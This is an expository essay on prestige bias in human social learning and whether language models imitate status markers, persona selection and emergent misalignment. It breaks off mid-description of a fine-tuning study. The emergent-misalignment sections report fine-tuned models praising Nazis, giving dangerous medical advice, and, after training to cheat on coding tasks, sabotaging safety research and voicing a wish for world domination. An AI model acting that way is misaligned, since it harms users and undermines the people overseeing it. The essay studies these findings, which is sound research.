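# Which human traits imitation learners copy, and whether prestige cues dominate

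## What prestige bias is and how language models imitate people

People learn a great deal by copying others, and they often cannot tell which parts of what they copy are useful. A boy who wants to become a hunter might spend his time around the best hunter in the camp. He learns to make a bow the way that man does, starts going to bed when he does, and wears the same kind of charm. The bow helps him hunt, and the sleep probably helps a little, since a tired hunter shoots badly. The charm does nothing, but the boy would need years of hunting with and without one to find that out. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) use a similar example in *Prestige-biased social learning*. They list bow-making, tracking and sleeping well among the things that might make a hunter good, and a magic charm among the useless things a learner may copy along with them.

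Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also imitate people. Developers train them to predict human writing, much of which comes from people whom others respect or from people trying to sound like them. The boy's problem therefore arises for language models too. A model trained on the writing of many surgeons might reproduce what surgeons know, or only how they talk. It might also give a surgeon's opinion more weight than a nurse's when the nurse is right.

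### Whom people copy

Researchers who study cultural evolution, meaning how skills, beliefs and customs spread and change, use the term social learning for picking up a behaviour from others instead of by one's own trial and error. It is cheap, but it can go wrong. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, recall an older theoretical result: copying people at random need not leave anyone better off than learning alone. The advantage has to come from being choosy. "Bias" in this literature means a tilt in whom or what people copy, and does not imply a mistake. The person whose behaviour someone copies is the demonstrator. (Many papers say "model", which becomes confusing once AI models enter the discussion.)

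If the boy picks the longest bow he sees, whoever owns it, he has a content bias, a tendency to remember or pass on some kinds of information regardless of the source. If he copies whoever brought home the most meat last season, he has a success bias, a tendency to copy people whose good results he can see. If he copies the man everyone else listens to, without having watched him hunt, he has a prestige bias, a tendency to learn from people to whom others freely give attention, respect or deference. Prestige bias is most useful when success is hard to judge. Large animals are scattered and the catch depends on more than skill, as Jiménez and Mesoudi note, so one season's meat is a poor guide to who hunts well.

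In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), a paper whose predictions many researchers have since tested, Henrich and Gil-White distinguished two ways to gain high status in a group. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, and others defer out of fear. Prestige rests on skill or knowledge that others want, so they defer freely, helping and flattering the skilled person in exchange for being allowed to stay close and learn. Once enough people do this, a newcomer can use the pattern of deference to decide whom to copy. Tracy and Witkower (2026) still make the same distinction between earned respect and forced compliance in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*.

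Deference that comes from admiration is harder to distinguish from deference that comes from pressure in writing than in person. An employee who quotes the chief executive approvingly in a memo may admire the executive or may want to stay employed. The wording can be the same in both cases, and a system that learns only from text has no other evidence of the motive.

Learners infer prestige from signs called prestige cues. A first-order cue is something about the demonstrator, such as a doctor's title. A second-order cue is how other people treat the demonstrator, as when everybody in a room turns to listen to one woman. Jiménez and Mesoudi consider second-order cues much harder to fake. Anyone can act confident, though. Tracy and Witkower describe the typical display of pride as an upright, expanded posture with the head tilted up by about 20 degrees, a small smile and the arms held out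 from the body. Observers read it as high status so readily that it can override contrary signs such as clothing. The display is easy to fake, but Tracy and Witkower suggest that social penalties for unearned pride deter people from faking it.

Prestige cues also depend on the audience. A suit that impresses a bank manager carries little prestige in the punk scene, where a coloured Mohawk carries more. In text, titles, affiliations and an assured tone are first-order cues, while citations, links and upvotes are second-order cues.

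It is possible to write the bias down exactly. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, built a simulation in which the weight that a learner puts on person j is, leaving aside a factor for distance,

(1 + Pⱼ)ˢ

where Pⱼ is that person's prestige, which grows whenever somebody defers to them and fades with time, and s is how sensitive learners are to prestige. With s at 0, prestige makes no difference. With s at 1, a person whose prestige is 9 gets ten times the weight of a person who has none. With s at 2 the ratio is a hundred to one, and because deference feeds back into prestige, an early lead can snowball. What matters for the comparison with machines is simply that the formula has a place for status.

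Someone who copies everything a demonstrator does will also copy actions that don't help produce the result, which psychologists call overimitation. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, a child watches an adult do something irrelevant, such as removing a bolt, before using a tool to take a sticker out of a transparent box. The experimenter records whether the child copies the irrelevant action. Henrich and Gil-White thought that copying everything could still be beneficial on balance when nobody knows which habit produces the result.

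### How a machine imitates

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. A developer records what a demonstrator did in many situations and uses ordinary supervised learning to train a system to output the same action in the same situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the formal version. Unlike the boy, the learner sees no rewards, so it has no information about whether an action turned out well. The field calls the demonstrator the "expert", but in the mathematics the expert can be any rule for choosing actions, good or bad. Behavioural cloning therefore has no built-in success bias, and a system given recordings of a bad hunter is trained to act like one.

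It has no built-in grasp of causes either. Suppose a driver slows down in heavy rain and also switches on the wipers. A system trained on recordings of that driver might learn to brake whenever the wipers move, even on a dry road when someone is just cleaning the windscreen. This is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on what caused it. The case of the charm is similar, except that the boy copies a useless action, while the car performs a useful action on the wrong signal.

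Language models learn by a special case of behavioural cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts token after token of a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts it so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

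L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The x's are the T tokens of the text, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. That token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

The loss has no term for the writer's status, so nothing in it corresponds to Morgan and colleagues' P. A sentence from a Nobel lecture and a sentence from an argument in a video's comments add the same amount to the loss if the model predicts them equally badly.

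Although the training objective doesn't weight text by its author's status, a model can still learn about status from the text it predicts. Bylines, titles and affiliations are part of that text, and a model that ignored them would predict worse, because professors and teenagers write differently and readers respond to them differently. The objective also sums only over the text the developer chose to collect, and that choice may not be neutral.

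Rohatgi and colleagues restate a guarantee that if a model can represent the true distribution of text, training on this loss brings the model closer to that distribution as the data grow. It would end up with skilled and unskilled writers in their actual proportions. But a model of limited capacity may be unable to represent all the text on the internet, and then the guarantee no longer applies. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether such a model will learn the surgeon's vocabulary before the surgeon's judgement. Such vocabulary is a surface marker, a visible feature such as tone, format or jargon that goes with competence without necessarily producing it.

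Training a predictor is the first step in making an assistant, and may be the larger part of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this training. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the main component of post-training at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. It teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest.

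Some training scores are based on human preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard process. Developers first tune a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and finally use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. These scores give the language model feedback on its answers, but they measure likely approval rather than success. If raters tend to prefer the more confident of two answers, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

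Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Barack Obama, and that continuing a forum thread requires a model of the people arguing in it, including their goals and writing styles. They call these simulated characters, each with its own manner and dispositions, personas. In their account, the assistant that users talk to is also a persona, which post-training has drawn out and refined.

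The demonstrator can also be another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. But Anthropic accused three other laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. The student model gets the stronger model's answers, but not whatever produced them.

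### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Prestige bias" in a language model could refer to what happens in training, how the model judges claims, or how it sounds. A model could have any one of these biases without the others.

Source weighting means learning more from some sources than from others during training. Suppose a developer puts one fact about beetles into ten journal articles and another, equally simple, into ten forum posts. If the trained model reproduces only the fact from the journals, it weights its sources. The same model might still ignore the names attached to two claims when a user asks it to compare them, and it might chat like a forum regular because raters liked that style.

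Status deference means giving a claim more weight, when answering, because of who is said to endorse it. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, held the content of papers fixed, varied the author details, and found that the model's verdict shifted with the authors' prestige. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the prestige of a person's institution clearly affected models' judgements but the apparent origin of the person's name had no measurable effect. Neither result requires source weighting, because a model that had learned equally from every writer would still have learned that human reviewers favour famous universities, and it could reproduce that preference. It could do so without writing in a grand style, since a reviewer's score can be just a number.

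Status display means producing text in the style of high-status speakers. A developer could tune a small model on a few thousand answers in the voice of a senior physician, and the model might soon sound like one. But its medical knowledge could still come from training that gave journals no more weight than forum posts, and it could still treat a professor's claim as no more credible than a hospital porter's.

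Deference, display and source weighting need different tests. Swapping the names on a paper measures only deference, and counting confident phrases measures display. To measure source weighting properly, a researcher has to control what goes into training, which is much more expensive.

There are three main views of what imitation does to a language model. The first is that imitators copy the marks of status before the behaviour that earns it, because the marks are easier to see. The second is that a text predictor learns every kind of speaker, respected or not, and that later training selects one of them to play the assistant. The third, more forgiving view is that following status cues is a reasonable way to guess who is reliable, as when a person chooses a doctor. The second and third views could both be right, because the second is mostly about which traits a model displays and the third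 is mostly about whom it defers to.

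## The view that imitators pick up status markers before causes

The basic reason to expect imitators to pick up a surgeon's manner before the surgeon's judgement is that the manner shows in nearly every sentence the surgeon writes, while the judgement shows only now and then. The case for this view combines an argument from cultural evolution, which explains why a sensible learner would copy useless habits at all, with a statistical argument, which explains why a language model might learn those habits first.

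### Why it can pay to copy everything

A boy in a hunting camp can't tell whether a hunter succeeds because of his bow, his sleeping habits or his lucky charm. Under the theory in *The evolution of prestige*, the boy may do best to copy all three. Jiménez and Mesoudi explain that natural selection should have favoured people who copied many of a prestigious person's traits in the hope that at least one of them mattered.

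Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the hunter has ten habits. One of them, his way of making bows, is worth 20 to anyone who learns it. The other nine do nothing for hunting and cost 1 each in time or discomfort. If the boy copies all ten, he gains 20 − 9 = 11. If he copies one at random, he has one chance in ten of gaining 20 and nine in ten of losing 1, which comes to 1.1 on average. Two random habits would bring him 2.2 and five would bring 5.5, so he has no reason to stop partway. In general, copying everything beats copying one habit at random whenever

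B > (n − 1)c

where B is the benefit of the useful habit, n is the number of habits and c is the cost of each useless one. If each useless habit cost 3, copying all ten would leave the boy 7 worse off, and he should leave the hunter alone.

He could also try to find out which habit matters. Someone who already knew would gain the full 20, so knowing is worth at most 9 to him, the total he loses to the useless habits. He would probably lose more than that by testing the habits one by one. *Model 4*, one of Mesoudi's online tutorials on simulating cultural evolution, suggests that this trade-off may explain why human cultures contain useless and even harmful traits.

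The case for copying everything is stronger when success requires several habits together. Suppose a successful hunter has ten habits. Making the bow and poisoning the arrows together yield a payoff of 20, but neither yields anything alone, and each of the other eight habits reduces the payoff by 1. Copying all ten yields 12, while copying one at random can never yield the 20 and loses 0.8 on average.

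*The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) describes explorers who copied only the part of a local practice that was easy to see. Robert Burke set out to cross Australia in 1860, and his party ran out of food on the way back. The men had seen Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, a fern, so they made it too. But nardoo is toxic unless processed properly, which the local people knew how to do and the explorers did not. Burke and his companion Wills died, poisoned and starving, although they seemed to be eating enough.

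These sums hold only if the boy can learn the useful habit as easily as the useless ones. But making a good bow takes practice, unlike wearing a charm. If he has only a 30% chance of mastering the bow, copying everything brings 0.3 × 20 − 9 = −3 on average, and he needs a 45% chance to break even. If markers are much easier to learn than skills, that helps explain why a learner would pick them up first, but it also weakens the reason for copying them at all.

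People may also listen to the prestigious on subjects outside their field for reasons other than wide copying. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an account of a study that asked people for their views on student activism. They moved towards an expert's opinion as readily when the expert's subject was the Ming dynasty as when it was student activism. They may have copied carelessly, or they may have thought that an expert on anything is probably clever. Jiménez and Mesoudi raise a similar possibility, that traits such as intelligence and perseverance bring success in many fields. Experiments on whether children are more likely to copy useless actions from high-status adults have given mixed results.

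### Markers that spread without being useful

Henrich and McElreath describe neutral and harmful traits as hitchhiking on useful ones. *Model 4* simulates this with 10,000 people, of whom 1% start with a useful trait that raises their payoff by 10%. Most of that 1% also have a useless trait, such as a tattoo, that most other people lack. Each new generation chooses whom to copy in proportion to payoff and takes both traits from the same person. The useful trait spreads to everyone and the tattoo to nearly everyone. If the two traits start out uncorrelated, the tattoo becomes more or less common only by chance.

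Because the tattoo spreads along with the useful trait in this model, hitchhiking explains why imitators would copy markers as well as causes, but not why they would copy markers first. The explanation is also weaker when the marker does harm. If the tattoo lowered its wearer's payoff by 4% of the basic payoff, the few skilled people without tattoos would do best. By the model's arithmetic, ignoring chance, they would be as numerous as the tattooed skilled people after about 80 generations, and would then outnumber them.

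A status marker can become more extreme if people copy the taste for it as well as the marker itself. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, called this the runaway process. Suppose fans copy both a successful footballer's tattoos and his liking for tattoos. They now judge other footballers partly by their tattoos, so heavily tattooed players attract more followers, who copy both the tattoos and the liking. The tattoos and the liking can then drive each other to greater extremes, regardless of how well the players play. Biologists explain peacocks' tails in a similar way, with offspring inheriting both the long tail and the preference for it. Boyd and Richerson suggested yam-growing in Micronesia as a possible human example.

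Status markers become exaggerated only under some conditions. Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, modelled a population in which people learn both their decorations and their taste in decorations from those who did and didn't find a mate. If popular people, who found mates, average 10 tattoos and unpopular people, who didn't, average 6, a newcomer's ideal is 10a + 6(1 − a), where a higher a means a stronger aversion to resembling the unpopular. The ideal is 9 tattoos when a is 0.75 and rises to 12, above the popular average, when a is 1.5. Nakahashi found that decorations settle back to the plainest form if everyone's ideal lies between the overall average and the popular average. Exaggeration needs either a strong aversion to unpopular people or an unusually high tolerance of them. The model is about mating, but Nakahashi thinks it may also apply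 to fashion.

Language models can produce something like a fashion craze. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) ran groups of language-model agents through five simulated days. Each day the agents shopped in a market, went about their private lives, and then went on first dates, where they could see what their partner was wearing and talked for 80 turns. When the simulation included dates, the agents bid up the prices of Rolex watches, Chanel handbags and Labubu dolls, and demand for the dolls rose as they became more expensive. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and agents bought fewer status goods. The effect also appeared with invented goods, so it can't come entirely from what the models already knew about famous brands. Fixing the initial prices made the agents buy even more status goods, which suggests that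 talk, rather than high prices, drove demand.

But the agents' tastes changed during those five days because their memories of the dates became part of the text they were responding to, not because anyone retrained the models. The underlying model had presumably learned from human writing that people come to want what their dates admire. This is evidence that a language model can act out a contest for status, but it isn't evidence about whether training teaches the model status markers before causes.

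Each generation of models would have to pass on both its manner and its taste for a runaway process to occur in training. Ordinary pretraining on human text doesn't meet this condition, because the model's preferences don't affect the text. A developer could create a loop by using one generation of models both to write example answers for the next and to score the next generation's attempts. A liking for confident answers might then pass down along with the confidence. Going by Nakahashi's result, it would probably also matter whether the scores kept rising for answers more confident than any in the examples.

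### A text predictor does not choose whom to copy

Henrich and Gil-White's theory is about how a learner chooses whom to copy and what to copy from that person. A language model in pretraining chooses neither, and its loss weights every writer's words equally.

The incentives also differ, because wearing the charm lowers the boy's payoff by 1, while failing to predict it raises a text predictor's loss. Any charm that appears in the text often enough is therefore worth learning, including those that bad hunters wear. The conclusion that imitators pick up useless habits thus holds for language models, perhaps more firmly than for people, but prestige is no longer the reason. Pretraining also has no equivalent of the skilled people without tattoos, whose success eventually drives out a harmful marker. As long as people keep writing in a harmful way, models will keep learning to predict it.

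Developers choose a model's demonstrators when they decide what to train it on. A company that pays doctors to write example answers has picked demonstrators for their success, and its model will learn whatever shows up in their writing. The same goes for a company that trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs. Henrich and Gil-White's argument fits these cases fairly well, although the company, not the model, chooses which demonstrators to copy.

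### Why a language model might learn the manner first

The statistical argument applies even if no one chooses a demonstrator. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation, and a surgeon writes a 200-token answer. Perhaps 190 of those tokens reflect the surgeon's manner, including the calm opening, careful qualifications and professional vocabulary. The other 10 are decisive because they contain the drug's name and the number of days before the operation to stop it.

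Suppose that a model near the start of training can improve by 0.5 nats on each manner token and by 2 nats on each decisive token. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. An improvement of 0.5 nats multiplies the probability given to the right token by about 1.6, and one of 2 nats multiplies it by about 7.4.) The possible gain is then 190 × 0.5 = 95 nats from the manner tokens and 10 × 2 = 20 nats from the decisive ones. Manner accounts for 83% of the total, even though the gain per token is four times as large for decisive tokens. For the two gains to be equal, 40 of the answer's 200 tokens would have to be decisive.

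Repetition increases the difference. If a thousand answers from surgeons share a manner but each depends on a different fact, the model trains on a thousand examples of the manner and only one of each fact.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they include every non-decisive token under manner. Much of the surgeon's answer is ordinary English that a hospital porter might also have written. Suppose 150 of the 190 tokens are of this kind, and only the other 40 make the writer sound like a surgeon. Those 40 account for 20 nats, the same as the decisive tokens. Most of the 83% then comes from learning to write English, and we can no longer use the calculation to tell whether the model will learn the surgeon's manner before the surgeon's advice.

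The argument is also more about the order in which a model learns than about where it ends up. Once the model has made 90% of the possible gain on manner, only 9.5 nats are left there. If it has made no progress on the decisive tokens, 20 nats are left on those, about two-thirds of the total remaining gain. A small model, or one whose training stops early, might learn little beyond the manner. A larger model with more training should learn more of the substance, if the text contains enough information to learn it from.

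A more serious problem is that nothing in the calculation refers to status. If the surgeon were a regular on a weightlifting forum, the manner tokens would contain slang and jokes, and the model would learn those first for the same reason. Cultural evolution researchers have a separate term, conformist bias, for copying what most people do, and it can work well without any information about status. In Henrich and McElreath's example, each villager has a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns work better than bows, and a newcomer who copies the majority of ten villagers will choose the blowgun about 75% of the time. A conformist exaggerates the proportions it observes, while a text predictor minimizes its loss by matching them, so the predictor isn't quite a conformist. But how early it learns something still depends on how common and predictable that thing is.

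Common and prestigious features sometimes coincide. A collection of journal articles and expert-written answers consists mostly of confident, educated prose, so a model trained on it would learn a high-status style early. In a collection of message-board posts, the common style might have no prestige outside the board.

### What the view predicts

The view has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, imitators learn surface features before substance, whoever they imitate. This predicts that a model trained on experts' answers will sound like an expert well before it can answer like one, and that the gap will be largest for small models and short training. The rival view is that a text predictor learns every kind of speaker and later training selects one. If the pretrained model already has a surgeon's knowledge, this view instead predicts that training it to sound like a surgeon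 will also bring out that knowledge.

On the view that status cues are a reasonable guide to reliability, deference should depend on how reliable the cues are. Suppose a model learns from text in which professors turn out to be wrong about some subjects more often than their students. If it treats titles as evidence, it should come to trust professors less on those subjects, but if it has picked up deference as a habit of human writers, it may keep deferring to professors as long as the writers do.

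The strong version of this view holds that imitators learn status markers before other features that are equally common and easy to predict. Neither of the rival views predicts this, and the token arithmetic doesn't either. To test it, a researcher could invent two groups of writers and give each a different harmless verbal quirk, making the quirks equally common and predictable. Other documents in the training text would praise and cite one group and ignore the other. The strong version predicts that the model will pick up the admired group's quirk first. If the model learns both at the same rate, the admiration made no difference.

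## The view that a text predictor learns every kind of speaker and training then selects one

A language model that could only write like a surgeon would do badly at predicting text about surgery, because much of it is written by patients, worried relatives and people who have misunderstood what they read. On this view, a model therefore learns all these speakers during pretraining, and post-training makes one character the default. If the assistant sounds like a surgeon, post-training favoured a surgeon-like character over the others the model had learned.

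The pseudonymous writer janus put forward an influential version of this view in the essay *Simulators*. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Janus argued that a model like GPT is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. Janus contrasted this with the imagined designs theorists had debated for the previous decade, such as the oracle, an AI that answers questions. On this view, a simulator favors none of its characters, just as the laws of physics apply equally to honest people and thieves.

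### Why a predictor has to learn unimpressive speakers

Suppose that laypeople write 90% of the posts on a health forum and doctors write the other 10%. When a post mentions a certain kind of drug, laypeople call it a "blood thinner" nine times out of ten, and doctors call it an "anticoagulant" nine times out of ten. The lay term then appears 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that treated every writer as a doctor would give that term a probability of only 0.1, and its average loss at this point in a post would be

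−(0.82 ln 0.1 + 0.18 ln 0.9) ≈ 1.91 nats

A model that matched the overall frequencies without regard to who was writing would have a loss of 0.47 nats. One that inferred the writer from the rest of the post would have a loss of 0.33. Copying only the prestigious is by far the worst of these strategies. Even if doctors wrote 90% of the posts, a model that copied only doctors would have a loss of 0.50 nats, still well above 0.33.

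The same goes for ignorance. To predict a student's wrong answer, a model has to represent what the student believes separately from what is true. Marks and colleagues give an example in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has had only pretraining, completed a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and doesn't know that he wants the job himself. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some representation of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants.

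Rank works similarly. A junior doctor writing to a consultant hedges, and the consultant often replies without hedging. A predictor has to learn both sides of the exchange, so it learns how to defer and how to receive deference. Whether an assistant defers or receives deference would then depend on which speaker its character resembles.

A model that learns from human speakers might also pick up their taste in stories. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found early evidence of this in 2023, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. In a transmission chain, each participant retells the previous one's version of a story. In five preregistered experiments, ChatGPT-3 retold material from earlier studies of people. Like people, the model favoured content that was negative, social, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive.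 It probably inherited these content biases from its training text. The experiments didn't vary the storyteller's status, so they don't test prestige bias.

A chain of retellings can reveal a preference too slight to notice in a single one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as models passed them from one to the next. The texts tended to drift towards particular end points. This pull was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

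### How one character becomes the default

Post-training needs a character to work on, and developers get one by prompting the base model to simulate a chatbot, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains. Marks and colleagues mention a simple prompt from 2021 that consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. Such a prompt makes a helpful speaker the most likely one to come next but adds nothing to the model's abilities.

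It also leaves a lot out. The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), about how the assistant character came to exist, attributes most of the character's noticeable traits either to choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or to the model filling in details that nobody had specified. A developer who asks for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant hasn't said where it went to school or how it dresses.

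The model may fill in these details oddly. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude was put in charge of a small vending business, it promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a navy blazer and red tie. Developers would have little reason to train an AI to claim that it wears a blazer. But many people who run businesses in stories wear one, so the model may have included the blazer as part of the role.

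Training a model to show one trait should therefore give it related traits too. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer, in other ways too. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, the model also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the 1880s. If a developer rewards a confident professional tone, the model might also adopt a professional's opinions and deference to other professionals, but it is harder to say whether it would gain a professional's knowledge.

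### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for bundling comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

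The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 that they registered in advance. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how broad the change was.

The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course. The code was almost the same, so bad code alone can't explain the misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe a similar finding at Anthropic, where training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented this.

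One strict version of the persona account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence about who is speaking. Some invented numbers show how this would explain both results. Suppose a model starts out 98.9% sure that the assistant is a competent, honest programmer, with 1% on a careless one and 0.1% on a malicious one. The malicious programmer slips a security hole into half of all answers, the careless one into 10% and the honest one into 0.1%. After two answers with holes, Bayes' rule gives

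P(malicious) = (0.001 × 0.5²) / (0.001 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.989 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.71

If the user had asked for the holes, all three programmers would have put them in, and the probability would have stayed at 0.001.

Real models don't update exactly as the formula predicts. After 6,000 such examples, the formula would make it almost certain that the assistant was malicious, yet most of the fine-tuned models' answers were fine. A malicious person may also give many normal answers, but Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version of the view somewhat too strong.

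*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also revised the result for requested code. It found that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on requested insecure code, but shows it when a prompt contains cues from the training, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers behaved similarly. They were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told them to format their answers like the code in the training examples.

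Asking for the bad code may have hidden the malicious character without keeping it out of the model. This fits the idea that a model can hold several characters and switch between them. It is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian explanation, under which requested code should be no evidence of malice.

Nadaf didn't find the original contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, so if anything the difference was reversed. The contrast did appear weakly in the first step of training, which pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers when the same code lacked the educational framing.

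Nadaf also looked for the character inside the model before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. Suppressing the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But suppressing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method didn't remove only the broad effect.

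About 82% of the pattern lay outside a corresponding pattern for style, such as formal or casual writing. This counts against the idea that a persona is just a manner of speaking, although eminent and obscure speakers may not differ in the same way as reckless and cautious ones.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the phenomenon as an erosion of the model's safety training. Erosion would also produce broad misbehaviour, but it doesn't obviously explain why the misbehaviour depends so much on context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

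### What researchers find inside the models

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders fitted to a base model typically still work well after post-training, so the model seems to keep most of its concepts. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

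Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that they called the Assistant Axis. The Assistant sits at one extreme of it, close to helpful, professional human characters. The axis also exists before post-training, when it appears to represent human characters of that kind, which would mean the default character starts out resembling people with respectable jobs.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the internal activity of base models as well as post-trained ones. This supports the claim that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse. Some features appear only after post-training, and they often relate to behaviour such as refusing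 requests. In one study, they made up less than 1% of all features.

### How much the persona explains

Even if an assistant has a persona, something else may drive part of its behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, the model is like an operating system that has no goals itself but runs characters that do.

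A "router", a simple mechanism for choosing characters, lies between these possibilities. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. A router could also produce status effects, such as playing a deferential junior for users who say they are professors and a confident expert for everyone else. It would then make little sense to ask how deferential "the Assistant" is.

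One test by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that a finished assistant is still a pure text predictor. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem, which it likes, or to help poison a city's water supply. They ended the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the model even when it was writing as the user, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence shows which explanation is correct.

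Heavy reinforcement learning could also weaken the account. Systems have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human games, so their pursuit of goals can't have come from human characters. Language models might acquire new behaviour in the same way. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, which suggests that later training mainly brings out existing abilities, but small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

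Marks and colleagues reply that developers mostly reward answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have given. Adapting an existing character produces such answers more simply than building a new kind of agent. The model could also gain new skills without losing the character. For example, it could play chess better than any person and still talk about it like a person. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the persona model did not become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They think it could become much less useful in future.

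### Whether the account predicts anything about status

The most important objection for prestige is that the persona account may be able to explain any result after the fact. In the invented example, a malicious programmer was five times as likely as a careless one to leave a security hole. If the two rates were swapped, the probability of malice after two holes would fall from 71% to 0.4%. Had the fine-tuned models stayed harmless, a defender of the account could have said that most insecure code comes from beginners. One reply is that the assistant in the training examples left a hole every time, which beginners don't do. But nobody has measured these probabilities for most traits, and the account doesn't predict whether the Assistant will resemble a Harvard professor or a night-school teacher.

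*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 7,216 short stories in which one human character helps another. In half of them, the person seeking help admits to being confused, and the helper responds with an odd reference to otters or octopuses. Objects mentioned in the narration, such as a branded cup, link the helper either to an elite university such as Harvard or MIT or to a less famous one such as the University of Northern Iowa. Helpers from elite universities favoured one animal and the rest favoured the other, and the researchers swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. The same process produced both sets of stories, apart from the university names.

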